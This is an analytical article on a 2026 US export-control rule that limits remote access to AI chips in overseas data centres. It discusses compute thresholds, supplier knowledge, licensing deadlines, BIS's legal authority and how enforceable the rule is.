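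Many data centres will first have to obtain the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. Without a disclosure clause like the one described earlier, Company A can refuse to name its tenants. The provider then can't give its supplier a full answer, and the presumption applies to the supplier's next shipment.

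### When the tenants change

A file that is accurate when the chips arrive can be out of date a month later. For example, a data centre might have no covered customers at delivery, then sign contracts with Company A and Company C. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the country, even though no chip moves. The operator needs a licence for that transfer if it knows the new use will take covered customers over 12 million TPP.

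Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that suppliers shipping without a licence must, in certain circumstances, notify recipients that a later restricted use needs BIS's authorisation. The notice becomes part of the operator's record. An operator that has signed for it will find it hard to claim that it didn't know the rule applied to installed chips.

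A data centre that was already providing "significant" compute to covered companies when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions", in words that Morrison Foerster quotes. The threat appears to be the loss of future chips, which matters mainly to operators that want to expand.

The provision is hard to apply. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the new licence would lift or define "significant", though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear which arrangements qualify. If Company A's 90-day reservation had begun by November 19, it would end before the deadline, and the provider might never apply for a licence.

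### What a complete file achieves

Suppose the provider's file on Company A is as good as it could reasonably be. It contains the register entries, an ownership chart that reaches Ms P, a sensible explanation for the 1,000 chips and Mr T's signed statement that Company A has no tenants. The chip supplier obtains a copy, sees no red flags and ships more servers under whatever destination licence it needs. But Mr T lied, and covered companies are using 12.7 million TPP.

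The supplier also needed a licence under section 744.24, given what was actually happening in the data centre. It probably did not break that section, because it didn't know the facts and had made a serious effort to learn them. The complete file supports the supplier's claim that it didn't know, but the use the rule was meant to prevent continues. An investigator would then turn to Mr T, whose false statement may itself be an offence.

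Other files lead to different conclusions:

| What the file contains | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Verified owners, a statement that there are no tenants, no red flags | The supplier had no reason to know of Company B | That Company B doesn't exist |
| A red flag with an explanation that the supplier checked | The supplier met its duty to ask | That the explanation was true |
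| A red flag with no follow-up | The supplier may have had knowledge | That a prohibited use took place |
| A covered tenant, with the data centre's total below 12 million TPP | Section 744.24 requires no licence | That the tenant's work is lawful under other controls |
| A covered tenant, with the total above 12 million TPP | The supplier knew and needed a licence | What the tenant did with the chips |

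If Company B were the data centre's only covered customer, its 500 chips would be below the threshold, and a perfect record of its identity and chip count would show that section 744.24 doesn't apply. But Company B might still be designing missiles, which other export controls address however few chips it uses. To show that the use was permitted, the provider would need evidence of the use itself or a licence that covers it.

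The exemption for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, has the same difficulty. According to WilmerHale, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A customer file can prove that a tenant runs an online shop, but not that the tenant never trains other models, such as a chatbot.

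Dates matter too, because the rule depends on what a supplier knew at the time of the transaction. If the provider discovers Company B in March, that doesn't show that the supplier knew about it in December. Likewise, the supplier can't use a check completed after the shipment to show that it asked beforehand.

### The government's case

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia gets much the same model as it would from its own chips in Shenzhen. If the United States restricts chips in order to limit the models, letting companies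 rent chips without limit defeats that purpose.

This is a good argument for some control on renting, but a weaker one for treating rentals exactly like sales, since a provider can cut off a tenant, as Heim and Egan argued. The rule partly reflects this difference. BIS will consider applications under section 744.24 case by case, but under its January 2026 policy it presumes refusal when a company headquartered in China wants to buy the chips for use in a third country.

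BIS's announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but remote computing looks more like a service. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

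BIS can reply that the new rule requires a licence for the chip, not the service. Export law has long restricted shipments according to what the buyer will do with the goods, and the regulations count a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. That seems a fairly secure basis for the duty on chip suppliers. The demand that existing data centres obtain licences is easier to challenge, because if the chips arrived lawfully and the tenants haven't changed, it is hard to identify any export or transfer for BIS to license.

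The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle much of this by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by November 18, when WilmerHale published its analysis. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. An opponent in court would certainly cite that support, though it doesn't prove that BIS lacks the authority, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have.

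A court may not hear the argument soon, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's export rules from most judicial review. The first test could come when BIS penalises someone.

### Reading the rule back to 2023

BIS maintains that its reading of the 2023 control about a data centre's main user describes what the law already required. It says companies in breach "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and National Law Review is scornful of them.

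The old wording gives BIS some support. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), written when BIS released the 2023 rules, describes a related control on chips going "to or for any company" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and "for" could include a tenant. But the same summary says the purpose was to stop companies from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, which concerns buying, not renting. That autumn BIS also asked the public how it should deal with remote access (Heim and Egan's comment was one of the replies), which it would have had less reason to do if it thought it had just restricted the practice.

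The government then tolerated such rentals for years, and companies signed large contracts on lawyers' advice that the rentals were legal. Punishing them now would raise the question of whether they had fair notice. Under BIS's reading, a data centre that carefully recorded in 2025 that a Chinese company would use 60% of its chips may also have created the best evidence against itself, while a less careful competitor has less to disclose. Operators who draw that lesson will keep poorer records, even though the rule depends on careful record-keeping.

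### Cost and enforceability

The threshold is low enough to affect many ordinary data centres. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer per year without a licence, although that limit applied to shipments and the new one applies to access. Operators have to renegotiate contracts, trace owners and keep a running total. Katten expects the rule to also affect banks and others that finance data centres.

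A small operator can avoid some of this expense. If it owns 700 H100s and has no linked sites, it can't exceed the threshold, whoever its tenants are, and it can show this with an inventory. It still has to watch for a Chinese tenant that takes more than half of its capacity, because of the 2023 control.

Companies that want to avoid the rule can use the same arithmetic. Company B could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without taking any of them over the threshold, if each had no other covered customers and more than 1,400 chips in total. Training one large model across ten sites would be slow and awkward, but running a finished model or many smaller experiments would not. Each data centre could correctly name Company B in its file, and each supplier could truthfully say that it knew of no data centre above 12 million TPP.

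BIS also depends on people outside the United States for most of its information. It can withhold future chips from an operator that misleads its supplier. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department might also use import restrictions or Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures could help confirm that Company A's 1,000 chips are still in Malaysia. The Malaysian authorities would also have to ask about tenants to find out that Company B is using half of the chips.
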